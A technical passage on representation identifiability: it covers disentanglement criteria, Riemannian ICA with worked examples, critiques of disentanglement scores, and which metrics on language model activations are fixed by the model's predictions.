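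Jᵤ • Jᵥ = 0

where • multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. Orthogonality only requires these products to add up to zero, so it allows positive and negative ones to cancel. Two separate dots meet the stricter criterion, but the position and brightness of a single dot don't, because both change the same pixels. Under Type D, each dot is therefore one factor with several dimensions.

A factor must also be irreducible, which means we can't split its directions into two groups that affect different pixels. Without this condition, a model could break a factor into pieces and regroup them with pieces of others. In the proof, if one true factor influenced two learned factors, the separate effects of the learned factors would split the true factor, contradicting its irreducibility.

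Real objects cast shadows and hide one another, so Matthes and colleagues also propose criteria that allow overlap:

- Type M lets two factors affect some of the same pixels, as long as neither one's pixels contain all of the other's. The theorem also requires that the learned Jacobian has no more non-zero entries than the true one, plus a condition that excludes certain cancellations. Unlike Type D, it depends on the choice of coordinates within each factor.
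- Type S requires that the Jacobian has fewer non-zero entries in coordinates that follow the factors than in any coordinates that mix them. For one-dimensional factors, this holds if each factor shares less than half of its pixels with the others. Matthes and colleagues note that one can't optimise this criterion directly in practice.
- Type H uses higher derivatives, and includes decoders that add up a separate contribution from each factor.

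Even the looser pixel criteria may fail for the lamp and the rabbit's pose, because moving the lamp can change almost every lit pixel of the rabbit.

The criteria apply to small neighbourhoods, but another theorem extends the result to the whole space. It assumes that the set of factor values is simply connected and stays in one piece when we hold any one factor fixed. It also places technical conditions on the true and learned decoders. These assumptions allow some combinations of factor values to be missing. For example, the L-shaped region in which objects on the right are always reddish violates the box assumption of Simon and colleagues but not this one, because every horizontal or vertical line through it is unbroken. If only objects in the middle must be reddish, the region is U-shaped. The line for blue then has two separate pieces, and a model could use different codes for blue on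 the left and on the right.

### Riemannian ICA

All these theorems assume one map from factors to observations that holds throughout the dataset. Cunningham asks instead which directions at a single data point correspond to independent factors. The method, Riemannian ICA, needs a metric G on the data space, a probability density and a base point x₀.

It uses normal coordinates around x₀. We choose perpendicular unit vectors at x₀ as axes and write them as the columns of a matrix J, so that JᵀGJ = I. To find the point with coordinates s, we leave x₀ with velocity Js and follow the geodesic for one unit of time. On a plane with its usual metric, this gives Cartesian coordinates centred on x₀. On a unit sphere with x₀ at the North Pole and the first axis pointing towards Greenwich, the point at latitude 60° on the Greenwich meridian is 30° from the pole, so its coordinates are (π/6, 0).

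Changing one normal coordinate while keeping the others at zero moves the point along a geodesic, and Cunningham treats these geodesics as the local factors. The metric determines the coordinates up to a rotation or reflection of the axes, which has to come from the density.

Ideally, the density p(s) would split into a product with one term per coordinate. Its logarithm would then be a sum of terms that each depend on one coordinate, so the mixed second derivatives of log p(s) would be zero. Such a split may be impossible in any neighbourhood, however small, so Cunningham tests a weaker condition, which concerns these derivatives only at x₀, where s = 0. The axes *pointwise disentangle* the data at x₀ if the matrix of second derivatives of log p(s) is diagonal there.

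Cunningham's main theorem gives that matrix in a form that doesn't depend on the original coordinates:

D = ∇² log ρ − ⅓ Ric

Here ρ is the density per unit of volume measured by the metric, and ∇² is the second derivative adjusted for a curved metric. Ric is the Ricci curvature, which describes how volumes near x₀ differ from those in flat space.

### Why a uniform sphere has no preferred axes

The curvature term is easiest to understand on the unit sphere. A circle at distance r from the North Pole has length 2π sin r, whereas a circle of radius r on a flat map has length 2πr. Normal coordinates therefore stretch the regions away from the pole, and evenly spread points look sparser there by the factor

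sin r / r ≈ 1 − r²/6

The logarithm of this factor is about −(s₁² + s₂²)/6, whose second derivatives form the matrix −⅓I. The formula gives the same matrix. For a uniform density, ρ is constant, so ∇² log ρ = 0. The Ricci curvature of the unit sphere equals its metric, so −⅓ Ric is −⅓I in any perpendicular unit axes.

This matrix is diagonal however we rotate the axes, so every choice of axes passes the test and none is preferred. The coordinates also aren't independent, because the next term in the logarithm, −r⁴/180, contains s₁²s₂² and so doesn't split into a sum of separate functions of s₁ and s₂. Passing the pointwise test is necessary for independence but not sufficient.

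Curvature can still separate larger factors. On a product of two uniform spheres with radii 1 and 2, D has the eigenvalue −1/3 twice and −1/12 twice, which distinguishes the tangent planes of the two spheres. If the radii are equal, all four eigenvalues are the same, so D can't separate the spheres, although holonomy can.

### The generalised eigenvalue problem

To find the axes, Riemannian ICA looks for a matrix J that satisfies two conditions:

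JᵀDJ = Λ and JᵀGJ = I

where Λ is diagonal. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. It differs from the ordinary one because G, rather than the coordinates, determines which axes are perpendicular.

For example, take the constant metric G = diag(9, 1) and a Gaussian density for which D has rows (−18, 3) and (3, −2). The solutions are the axes (1/3, 1)/√2 and (1/3, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues −1 and −3. These axes are perpendicular under G, where a step of 1/3 in the first coordinate is as long as a step of 1 in the second, but not under the usual dot product.

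If all the eigenvalues are different, the axes are unique up to order and sign. This condition isn't the same as the one for linear ICA, as some densities on an ordinary flat plane show:

| Density | D at the centre | Linear ICA | Riemannian ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform square | 0 | Finds the axes | Finds no preferred axes |
| Gaussian, variances 1 and 1 | −I | Finds no preferred axes | Finds no preferred axes |
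| Gaussian, variances 1 and 4 | diag(−1, −1/4) | Finds no preferred axes | Finds the axes |

The uniform distribution on a square is the standard example in which independence identifies the factors, but its density is constant inside the square, so the density's second derivatives there contain no information about the corners. Riemannian ICA succeeds on Gaussians with unequal variances because the metric fixes their scales, as an isometry does.

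### The source-recovery test

Cunningham tested the method on a sphere, a hyperbolic space and a flat torus, each with 32 dimensions, and on a 36-dimensional space of positive definite matrices. For each space, Cunningham drew independent sources from logistic distributions, which resemble Gaussians with heavier tails, and chose random axes at a fixed base point. Cunningham then turned each list of sources into an observation by following geodesics from that point. Each source had a scale 15% smaller than the one before it, so the eigenvalues of D were all different.

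The baselines were FastICA, a standard algorithm for linear ICA, and a nonlinear ICA model restricted to conformal maps. Cunningham ran both on two descriptions of each space. The scores are average correlations between the true sources and the matching recovered ones:

| Space and coordinates | Riemannian ICA | FastICA | Conformal ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, surrounding space | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
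| Sphere, stereographic projection | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Hyperbolic, surrounding space | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Hyperbolic, ball model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Torus, angles | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Torus, sines and cosines | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Matrices, entries of the logarithm | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Matrices, raw entries | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

FastICA did well in favourable coordinates because most samples were close to the base point, where the map from sources to observations is nearly linear. The map is much less linear when the observations are sines and cosines or the raw entries of a matrix. The conformal model had trouble with the smallest sources, which Cunningham attributes to its training objective. When the number of dimensions doubled, its correlation fell to about 0.5 even in the more natural coordinates, while Riemannian ICA stayed at 1.00.

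The comparison gives Riemannian ICA a large advantage, because it received the exact metric, the exact density and the base point from which the data were generated, whereas FastICA received only samples. Cunningham computed D from the known source density and axes, after checking that this shortcut agreed with the full formula wherever both were practical. Riemannian ICA always used one set of coordinates per space, so its equal scores in each pair of rows follow from the theory and aren't separate evidence. The test confirms that the equations recover the sources when the inputs are perfect, but it doesn't measure how errors in an estimated density or metric would affect the answer.

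### Where it fails and what it costs

Cunningham varied the scales of the sources to bring the eigenvalues of D closer together. For a logistic source with scale β, the eigenvalue at the base point is −1/(2β²), so equal scales give equal eigenvalues. Riemannian ICA remained accurate until the gap between eigenvalues was small, then failed. FastICA got worse earlier. Linear ICA doesn't need different scales, but enlarging the small sources to match the others also moves the samples away from the base point. In 32 dimensions, their typical distance from it rises from about 1 to about 3, where a linear approximation is much less accurate.

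Distance from the base point is also a problem for Riemannian ICA. On a circle of radius 1, a source value of 3.5 moves the point more than halfway round, so the shortest way back to the base point is in the other direction and the recovered value is 3.5 − 2π, or about −2.8. In the experiments, recovery failed once the sources were large enough to move samples outside the region where each point has a unique shortest geodesic to the base point.

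Applying the method to a pretrained encoder currently takes too much computation. Computing D requires differentiating through the network three times, once for the metric and twice more for the curvature. The method also needs the log-density of the data in closed form, which isn't available for most datasets. Cunningham leaves a scalable algorithm to future work. Such an algorithm would still give separate axes at each base point, and the theory doesn't determine which axis at one image corresponds to which at another.

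## Scoring a claimed factorisation

Cunningham scored Riemannian ICA by correlating each recovered coordinate with one true source, whereas Dang-Nhu and colleagues checked whether different factors changed independent subspaces. Both methods scored close to 1, but the numbers aren't comparable. For example, a perfect circular code for hue would score below 1 on Cunningham's measure.

A score should be high for every representation that meets the chosen definition and low for every one that doesn't. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concluded that the scores of the time did neither. One reason is that scores based on a single coordinate per factor can't work for pose, which takes three numbers.

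The score must also be unaffected by any change that the claim allows. Suppose a theorem guarantees recovery up to an invertible remapping of each factor, and a model encodes a standard Gaussian factor z as z³. The code determines z, but its linear correlation with z is only 0.77. Their rank correlation is 1. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found many mismatches of this kind between score and claim. They computed their codes from known factors by formula, without training, so any misleading result came from the score.

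### Scores for single coordinates

The mutual information I(v; z) measures how much knowing a coordinate v reduces the uncertainty about a factor z, and the entropy H(z) is the total uncertainty. For each factor zₖ, let v and v′ be the coordinates with the highest and second-highest mutual information. With K factors, the mutual information gap is

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(v; zₖ) − I(v′; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

The mutual information gap equals 1 if, for every factor, one coordinate determines its value and no other coordinate contains any information about it. Locatello and colleagues estimated the gap from 10,000 images, dividing each coordinate's values into 20 bins.

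DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a predictor for each factor, often a set of decision trees, and records how important each coordinate is to it. For coordinate j, let Hⱼ be the entropy of its importance across the factors, scaled so that the maximum is 1, and let ρⱼ be its share of the total importance. The disentanglement part is

D = Σⱼ ρⱼ(1 − Hⱼ)

Completeness applies the same idea to the spread of one factor over several coordinates, and informativeness is the prediction error.

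The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate, choosing the pairs that give the largest total absolute correlation, and averages those correlations. Joshi and colleagues found MCC in 25 of the 62 papers they reviewed on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning.

MIG and DCI disentanglement scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues show two trained models that look about equally disentangled. The first scores 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while the second scores 0.33 and 0.94.

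### Scores for subspaces

Painter and colleagues compare the directions in which actions move the vector. If an action on one factor changes the vector by Δₐ and an action on another changes it by Δ_b, the overlap is

|Δₐ · Δ_b| / (‖Δₐ‖ ‖Δ_b‖)

The Independence score takes the largest overlap for each pair of factors, averages over the pairs and subtracts the result from 1. The printed formula divides by s! for s factors, which equals the number of ordered pairs only when s is 2 or 3. With four factors, it divides the sum over 12 pairs by 24, so the score can't fall below 0.5. If the paper's code follows the formula, the reported score of 0.88 for an ordinary VAE on four-factor images should be 0.76.

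The linear definition doesn't require the parts to be perpendicular, but this score does. Suppose two factors a and b each take the values 1 and −1, and the code is (a + b, a + 2b). Flipping a moves the code along (1, 1), and flipping b moves it along (1, 2). Each line is a valid part, but their overlap is 3/√10, so the score is only 0.05.

Tonnaer and colleagues measure equivariance directly. Suppose each image xₙ comes from one starting image x₀ by a known transformation gₙ. If the model h is equivariant under a linear action ρ, undoing gₙ on the vector h(xₙ) gives h(x₀) every time. Their score is the spread of the results:

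(1/N) Σₙ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹h(xₙ) − M‖², where M = (1/N) Σₙ ρ(gₙ)⁻¹h(xₙ)

A score of zero is best. The full definition weights the transformations by their probability, uses a norm that depends on the encoder and the action, and takes the smallest spread over all linearly disentangled actions ρ. For factors that rotate around a circle, the practical version handles one factor at a time. It subtracts the average over that factor's transformations, projects the vectors onto the two directions of greatest variation, and tries different whole-number rotation speeds to find the smallest spread. It then averages these smallest spreads over the factors.

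Pfau and colleagues evaluated GEOMANCER using the mean angle between subspaces, which averages the largest angle between each recovered subspace and the true one. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosine of that angle is the smallest singular value of UᵀV.

| Score | What the user must supply | Changes that a perfect score survives |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | The value of every factor for each observation | Reordering the coordinates and remapping each one |
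| DCI disentanglement | The same values, and a trained predictor | Any invertible remapping within a factor's part |
| MCC | The same values | Reordering, rescaling and shifting the coordinates |
| Independence | Vectors before and after actions, and the factor each action changes | Rotating the whole vector |
| Tonnaer and colleagues' score, practical version | The transformation behind each image, for all combinations | Rotating the whole vector |
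| Mean angle | The true directions of each factor at every point | Any change of basis within a part |

### Hue as a cosine and a sine

Take a wrapped grid with four columns and four hues, all combinations equally common. A circular code stores hue c = 0, 1, 2, 3 as

(cos(πc/2), sin(πc/2))

and the column x in the same way in two further coordinates. It meets the linear definition exactly, because each step is a quarter turn in one plane.

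The hue has an entropy of 2 bits. Its cosine is 1, 0, −1 and 0 for the four hues. Two of them share a value, so the cosine gives 1.5 bits of information about the hue. The sine is 0, 1, 0 and −1, which also gives 1.5 bits. The gap is (1.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0. It is also 0 for the column, so the MIG is 0.

The subspace scores are perfect. A hue step and a column step change different coordinates, so their overlap is 0 and the Independence score is 1. The score of Tonnaer and colleagues measures the spread after turning each hue's vector back by c quarter turns. The result is (1, 0) every time, so the spread is 0. The mean angle is also 0 if a method returns the two planes.

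Two other codes for the same grid show how differently the scores behave:

| Code | Meets the linear definition | MIG | DCI | MCC | Independence | Tonnaer and colleagues (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular, four coordinates | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0 |
| (x, c) | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (4x + c, 0) | No | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 6.4 |

The code (x, c) separates the factors but has no linear action, and only the last score detects this. A high Independence score therefore doesn't show by itself that a code meets the linear definition.

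Trained models show the same pattern. Painter and colleagues measured an Independence score of 0.99 but a MIG of 0.02 for Forward-VAE, which learns a circular code for position. Joshi and colleagues found an MCC of about 0.85 when they stored each factor as a sine and a cosine. The MCC fell to about 0.65 when they spread each factor over ten coordinates, although the factors remained fully recoverable.

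### High scores for codes that fail

The third code in the table stores the column and the hue in a single number, yet its MIG is 1. Locatello and colleagues explain that MIG falls when a factor is spread over several coordinates, but not when several factors share a coordinate. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) found an example of such sharing in a model trained on rendered rooms. Size and colour both had their highest mutual information with the same coordinate.

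They also describe a case that is harder to detect, in which several coordinates together reveal a factor that none of them reveals alone. A small version has two independent factors, colour a and shape b, each equal to 1 or −1, and the code

(a, b, ab)

The product ab has no mutual information with a or b, so the MIG is 1. Decision trees can predict each factor from its own coordinate, so DCI can also be 1. But changing either factor changes ab, and the linear definition excludes this kind of tensor product. The Independence score is 0.5. Mahon and colleagues propose removing a factor's own coordinate and training a network to predict the factor from the rest. In this example, the network would still be able to predict a, because b times ab equals a.

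An older test, the BetaVAE score, fixes one factor, varies the others and uses a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, report a β-VAE that scores 100% on this test, and treat this as a weakness of the score. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains that the classifier can succeed when all but one of the factors are disentangled, because if the coordinates of all the other factors vary, the remaining factor must be the fixed one. On Painter and colleagues' wrapped grid, a FactorVAE model scored 0.995 on this test without learning a linear disentangled representation, and its DCI disentanglement was only 0.09.

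Correlated factors can inflate MCC. Suppose pose and lighting are each a single number, p and l, with equal variances, and a model stores 2p + l and p + 2l. The MCC is 0.89 if p and l are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the code is equally entangled. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 as the correlation does, but this isn't true of every mixture. For p + l and p − l, MCC falls towards 0.5.

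For correlated factors, they recommend R², the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the learned vector explains. R² also suits factors with several dimensions. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) uses MCC for variables that should be recovered one by one, and R² for a block that is identifiable only as a whole. However, a regression on the whole vector, as in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026), can show that the information is present but not that it is separated. For example, if p is pose and l is lighting, R² is 1 for the code (2p + l, p + 2l), although both coordinates mix the two factors. Testing separation requires predicting pose from the pose part alone, and then from the rest of the vector. If pose and lighting are correlated, the rest will predict pose to some extent even in a perfect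 code, so its R² should be compared with the R² of predicting pose from the true lighting.

A code can also score well by discarding information. Joshi and colleagues kept only one of ten factors, and MCC was still 1 because they averaged only over matched pairs. The practical score of Tonnaer and colleagues, as printed, is 0 for a model that sends every image to the same vector. It is also 0 for a model that adds the circular codes for position and hue in a single plane, even though swapping the two angles leaves the vector unchanged. So the printed score isn't always the upper bound on the full score that they describe, and the map's injectivity needs a separate test.

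### Checks on any claim

1. Who supplied the true factors, and for what? All the scores above need them, so a method that uses a score to choose its settings isn't unsupervised. The truth can also enter through a method's input, as it did when GEOMANCER received the true states.

2. What would chance give? With half as many coordinates as samples, Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for random numbers. They advise distrusting MCC when the number of coordinates, m, exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, n. But their own estimate for noise grows like √(2 log m / n), which is only about 0.13 for 64 coordinates and 500 samples, a case that breaks the rule. Scoring random vectors of the same size, which they also recommend, is more reliable. For angles, chance on the bunny images was 1.26 radians, so an error of 1.2 would mean little.

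3. Does the result hold for other seeds? Painter and colleagues averaged three runs per model. In one of their tables, an ordinary VAE has a higher Independence score than a β-VAE (0.79 against 0.58), and in another it has a lower one (0.63 against 0.81). The number of labelled examples matters too. Locatello and colleagues found that scores were fairly stable with 10,000 examples and much less so with 100.

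4. Does the result hold in other coordinates? A change that the claim allows shouldn't affect the score. With six hues instead of four, the circular code has a MIG of 0.13 for hue, but rotating its plane by 10° reduces this to 0, although the linear definition doesn't distinguish between the two versions. A change that the claim rules out, such as mixing pose with lighting, should make the score worse.

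5. Did anyone test unseen combinations of factors? Mahon and colleagues propose training on blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, and then testing whether a classifier can identify yellow circles from the encoder's output. The models they tried generally did poorly. The object rotations that Dang-Nhu and colleagues left out of training are a similar test. A random split of the data can miss this kind of failure.

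## Which distances a language model's training fixes

We can compare images by pixel distance, though imperfectly, but text has no obvious equivalent. We can, however, measure the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word.

The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words (the examples here use whole words). At each layer, it computes one vector per token, called an activation. To turn the last activation h, a vector of d numbers, into probabilities, the model multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row wₜ for each word t. The products wₜ·h are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

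p(t | h) = exp(wₜ·h) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h)

Some models also add a constant to each logit. We can include it by appending a 1 to h and the constant to wₜ.

Let A be any invertible d × d matrix. If we replace every h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹, the logits are still WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, so the probabilities don't change. As with the latent vectors of image models, the output distribution therefore doesn't determine a Euclidean metric on activations. A particular set of trained weights still has one, but that metric depends on which of the equivalent models training reached.

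### Models with equal predictions

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under a mild diversity condition, only linear changes to the last activation are possible. Suppose two models have the same vocabulary and the same d, and give the same probabilities after every text. Suppose also that they meet the diversity condition, which requires d pairs of words whose differences wₛ − wₜ are linearly independent in both models, and so at least d + 1 words. Then a single invertible matrix A gives h′ = Ah for every text.

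The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two words removes the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

(wₛ − wₜ)·h = (w′ₛ − w′ₜ)·h′

If the d differences are the columns of L in one model and L′ in the other, then Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′. Since L′ is invertible, h′ = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀh.

The predictions determine only the differences between word vectors, because adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Roeder and colleagues' claim that the word vectors are also related by a matrix is therefore not quite right. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states the result for differences, which change by the inverse transpose of A.

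Marconato and colleagues also drop the diversity condition and allow models with different d. Suppose a model has three words and three-dimensional activations. The differences between its word vectors span at most a plane, and the part of h perpendicular to this plane never affects the probabilities, so it can be any function of the text, however nonlinear. They prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if their activations are linearly related after a projection that removes such parts, and their word differences are related by a matching linear map. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, so it has enough tokens to meet the diversity condition, although the count alone doesn't guarantee that it does.

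These theorems require exactly equal predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that real models may not meet this requirement, because d limits the distributions they can represent and softmax never gives any text a probability of zero.

### Models with nearly equal predictions

Nearly equal predictions guarantee much less than exactly equal ones. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close while their activations stay far from linearly related. In the first model, all word vectors have length ρ, and each activation is closest in direction to one of them. The second model rearranges the word vectors and moves the activations closest to each vector along with it. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same words, so the Kullback–Leibler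 (KL) divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, tends to zero. But the activations don't depend on ρ, and for some rearrangements no linear map relates the two models' activations.

The proof of linear identifiability uses the ratios between the probabilities of all words, including improbable ones. KL divergence gives improbable words little weight, so it can be small even when those ratios differ greatly. Nielsen and colleagues observed a similar effect in image classifiers that performed about equally well but had dissimilar representations. The problem may be milder for language models, because many texts have several plausible continuations. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions, which guarantees that models close by this measure have similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider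 networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

The evidence from trained language models is encouraging but limited. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences by finding the linear maps under which two sets of vectors correlate best. Across models, the last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. However, the models belong to one family, and the comparison first kept only the leading principal components, a step that depends on Euclidean distances.

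### What a linear change does to a factorisation

A linear change keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. If the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest", then the log-ratio of the first two words' probabilities is the same multiple of the log-ratio for the other two after every text. Equivalent models make the same predictions, so under diversity the differences are parallel in all of them. Marconato and colleagues prove similar results for linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property from an activation, showing that such properties hold in all equivalent models or in none.

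An invertible linear map A from one model's activation space to another's also preserves linear disentanglement. If the first model's space splits into parts Z₁ and Z₂, the second's splits into AZ₁ and AZ₂, and a matrix R that acts on the first model's space becomes ARA⁻¹ on the second's. Whether such a split exists therefore doesn't depend on A.

Finding the split is harder, because many methods need angles or distances. Two directions that are perpendicular in one model may be 45° apart in an equivalent one. Cosine similarities, principal components and nearest neighbours can also differ between equivalent models, and GEOMANCER did no better than chance after a random linear map was applied to its input. A small cosine between two feature directions is therefore weak evidence that they belong to different factors.

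Researchers nevertheless keep finding parallel patterns when they apply principal component analysis to language models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some models over others that make the same predictions. If so, Euclidean distances could still be useful, but we would have to justify them by how training works rather than by the predictions alone.

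### A metric from the predictions

We can avoid the ambiguity by measuring how much a step changes the predictions. The Fisher metric, which goes back to C. R. Rao, measures such changes between probability distributions. We can pull it back to activations in the same way as a metric on images. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the pulled-back metric for softmax.

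The gradient of log p(t | h) with respect to h is wₜ − w̄, where w̄ = Σₛ p(s | h)wₛ is the average word vector under the model's prediction. The Fisher matrix is the expected product of this gradient with itself:

G(h) = Σₜ p(t | h)(wₜ − w̄)(wₜ − w̄)ᵀ

Expanding the product and using w̄ = Wᵀp gives

G(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

G is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The squared length of a small step δ is δᵀGδ, which is the variance of the changes in the logits, wₜ·δ. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and the variance is zero. For small steps, half the squared length approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions.

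The change by A turns the step δ into Aδ and G into (A⁻¹)ᵀGA⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so lengths and angles stay the same, as with the pullback metric on images.

A model with a three-word vocabulary could assign the vector (1, 0) to "cat", (0, 1) to "dog" and (0, 0) to "fish". At h = (ln 2, 0), the exponentials of the logits are 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The matrix G has rows (0.25, −0.125) and (−0.125, 0.1875).

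Now let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The vector for "cat" becomes (1, −1), and the other two word vectors don't change. The new G has rows (0.25, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.6875). We can compare a step that raises only the logit of "cat" with one that raises only the logit of "dog":

| | Original model | After the change by A |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" step | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| "Dog" step | (0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
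| Euclidean lengths | 0.100 and 0.100 | 0.100 and 0.141 |
| Euclidean angle | 90° | 45° |
| Fisher lengths | 0.050 and 0.043 | 0.050 and 0.043 |
| Fisher angle | 125° | 125° |

The "cat" step has squared length 0.0025, and the KL divergence it causes is 0.00125, as the approximation predicts.

### Where the Fisher metric nearly vanishes

When the model is almost certain of the next word, the Fisher metric is close to zero in every direction. At h = (6.9, 0), "cat" has probability 99.8%, and the "cat" step of 0.1 has length 0.0045, less than a tenth of its earlier length. Steps in directions that affect only improbable words are also very short, even if those directions carry information a reader would care about. If the word differences don't span the whole space, steps in some directions have length exactly zero.

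Mabrok suggests adding a small multiple of the Euclidean metric to keep all lengths positive, much as Cunningham does for encoders. But this makes distances arbitrary again where the Fisher metric is weakest.

The Fisher metric also may not split into the factors. With three words, the map from the word probabilities p to (2√p₁, 2√p₂, 2√p₃) preserves Fisher lengths, so the whole activation plane has the geometry of an eighth of a sphere of radius 2. No two activations are more than π apart, however long the vectors are. Like the octant of the globe, this surface can't split into two factors.

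A different vocabulary can give a product metric, such as one containing only "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs", with the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each probability is then a product of one term for the animal and one for the number, so G is diagonal and each diagonal entry depends only on its own coordinate. If we add the word "the" with the vector (0, 0), its probability depends on both coordinates, and the metric is no longer a product. A real vocabulary is much less regular than these four words, so there is little reason to expect its metric to be an exact product.

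### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), choose a metric that is the same everywhere. They want concepts that can vary freely of one another, such as the language of a word and its grammatical gender, to have perpendicular directions. For two differences u and v between word vectors, their causal inner product is

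uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors with every word in the vocabulary weighted equally. The corresponding squared length for a step δ in the activations is δᵀCδ. So C is the Fisher matrix at a point where all words are equally likely, used at every activation. Like the Fisher metric, it survives a change by A.

In the three-word example, C has rows (2/9, −1/9) and (−1/9, 2/9). The "cat" step has length 0.047 everywhere, including where the model is 99.8% certain. This avoids the near-zero lengths, but a rare word counts as much as a common one, and splitting words into different tokens would change C. Training doesn't fix the equal weighting, which is an assumption about which words matter. The metric is also flat on the full activation space, so holonomy there can't identify any factors.

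### Metrics and tests from 2026

The theorems of Roeder and Marconato and the work of Park and colleagues appeared at peer-reviewed conferences. Three papers from 2026 on the geometry of language models appear to be preprints, and their experiments still need independent replication.

Mabrok tested six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters but reported no test that involved computing G. One estimator, applied to about 1,800 activations per layer, gave a peak of 19 to 22 dimensions along which the activations vary, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. These estimates use distances between raw activations, so with finite data they could change under A.

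Another test used the gap between the two highest logits, which doesn't depend on A. Mabrok's theory predicts that the region where this gap is below a small threshold ε has volume proportional to ε. On a logarithmic plot, the measured slopes were between 0.87 and 1.12, close to the predicted 1. But the test counted how often small gaps occurred in text, rather than measuring volume under the Fisher metric. Almost any quantity with a positive, finite density near zero would also give a slope of about 1, so the result is weak evidence about the metric.

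Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, train a separate encoder instead of using the output distribution. The encoder compresses activations from the ninth layer of BERT, an older language model, from 768 numbers to 64. Its Jacobian J gives a 64 × 64 matrix for each token, computed from JJᵀ. They average these matrices over a sentence with a mean suited to positive definite matrices, and train a classifier on the result. They acknowledge that JJᵀ isn't strictly a pullback metric. It also depends on the coordinates used for the activations, because it starts from Euclidean distances between them.

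On three tasks (grammatical acceptability, commonsense claims and textual entailment), this worked better than averaging the activations. On a fourth, designed so that the claims alone give no clue to the answer, its AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.507, about the 0.5 expected by chance. An encoder with random weights also beat averaging on the first three tasks, and training it added only 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points of AUC. Konior and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from how the method combines tokens rather than from a learned metric. The classifier may also benefit because the matrices have 2,080 independent entries, while an average activation has 768.

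In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied curved paths through a model's activations and did not propose a Fisher metric. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions roughly matched that distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Moving the activations halfway along the straight line between the curve's ends gave predictions centred near 500 but spread too widely, while moving them along the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

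The failure of the straight line doesn't depend on A, because linear maps preserve midpoints. But it is surprising at the last activation, because the probabilities at a midpoint there are proportional to the square root of the product of the probabilities at the two ends. If the ends are exact normal distributions with means 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the midpoint is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation, so the extra spread must have another source. The model's probabilities may not follow a normal distribution far from the mean, and Sarfati and colleagues steered activations before a final normalisation step, which is nonlinear. A curve in the activations is therefore not enough to show that the factor itself is curved.

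### Why earlier layers are harder

The identifiability theorems cover only the activation that W multiplies, but Sarfati and colleagues displayed their curves at layer 14, and Konior and colleagues used layer 9. Later layers transform earlier activations nonlinearly. If we replace an earlier activation a with φ(a), where φ is any smooth invertible function, the predictions stay the same as long as the next layer begins by undoing φ. Even straight lines and subspaces can become curved under this change. A real layer can't undo every φ, so a fixed architecture allows fewer alternatives, but the theorems don't determine which ones remain.

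We can still pull the Fisher metric back through the rest of the network. If J is the Jacobian of the map from a to h, the metric on the earlier layer is

JᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)WJ

Like the pullback metrics for images, this metric gives the same lengths after a smooth change of coordinates, but it gives length zero to any direction that has no effect on the later layers' output. Computing it requires differentiating through all of those layers.

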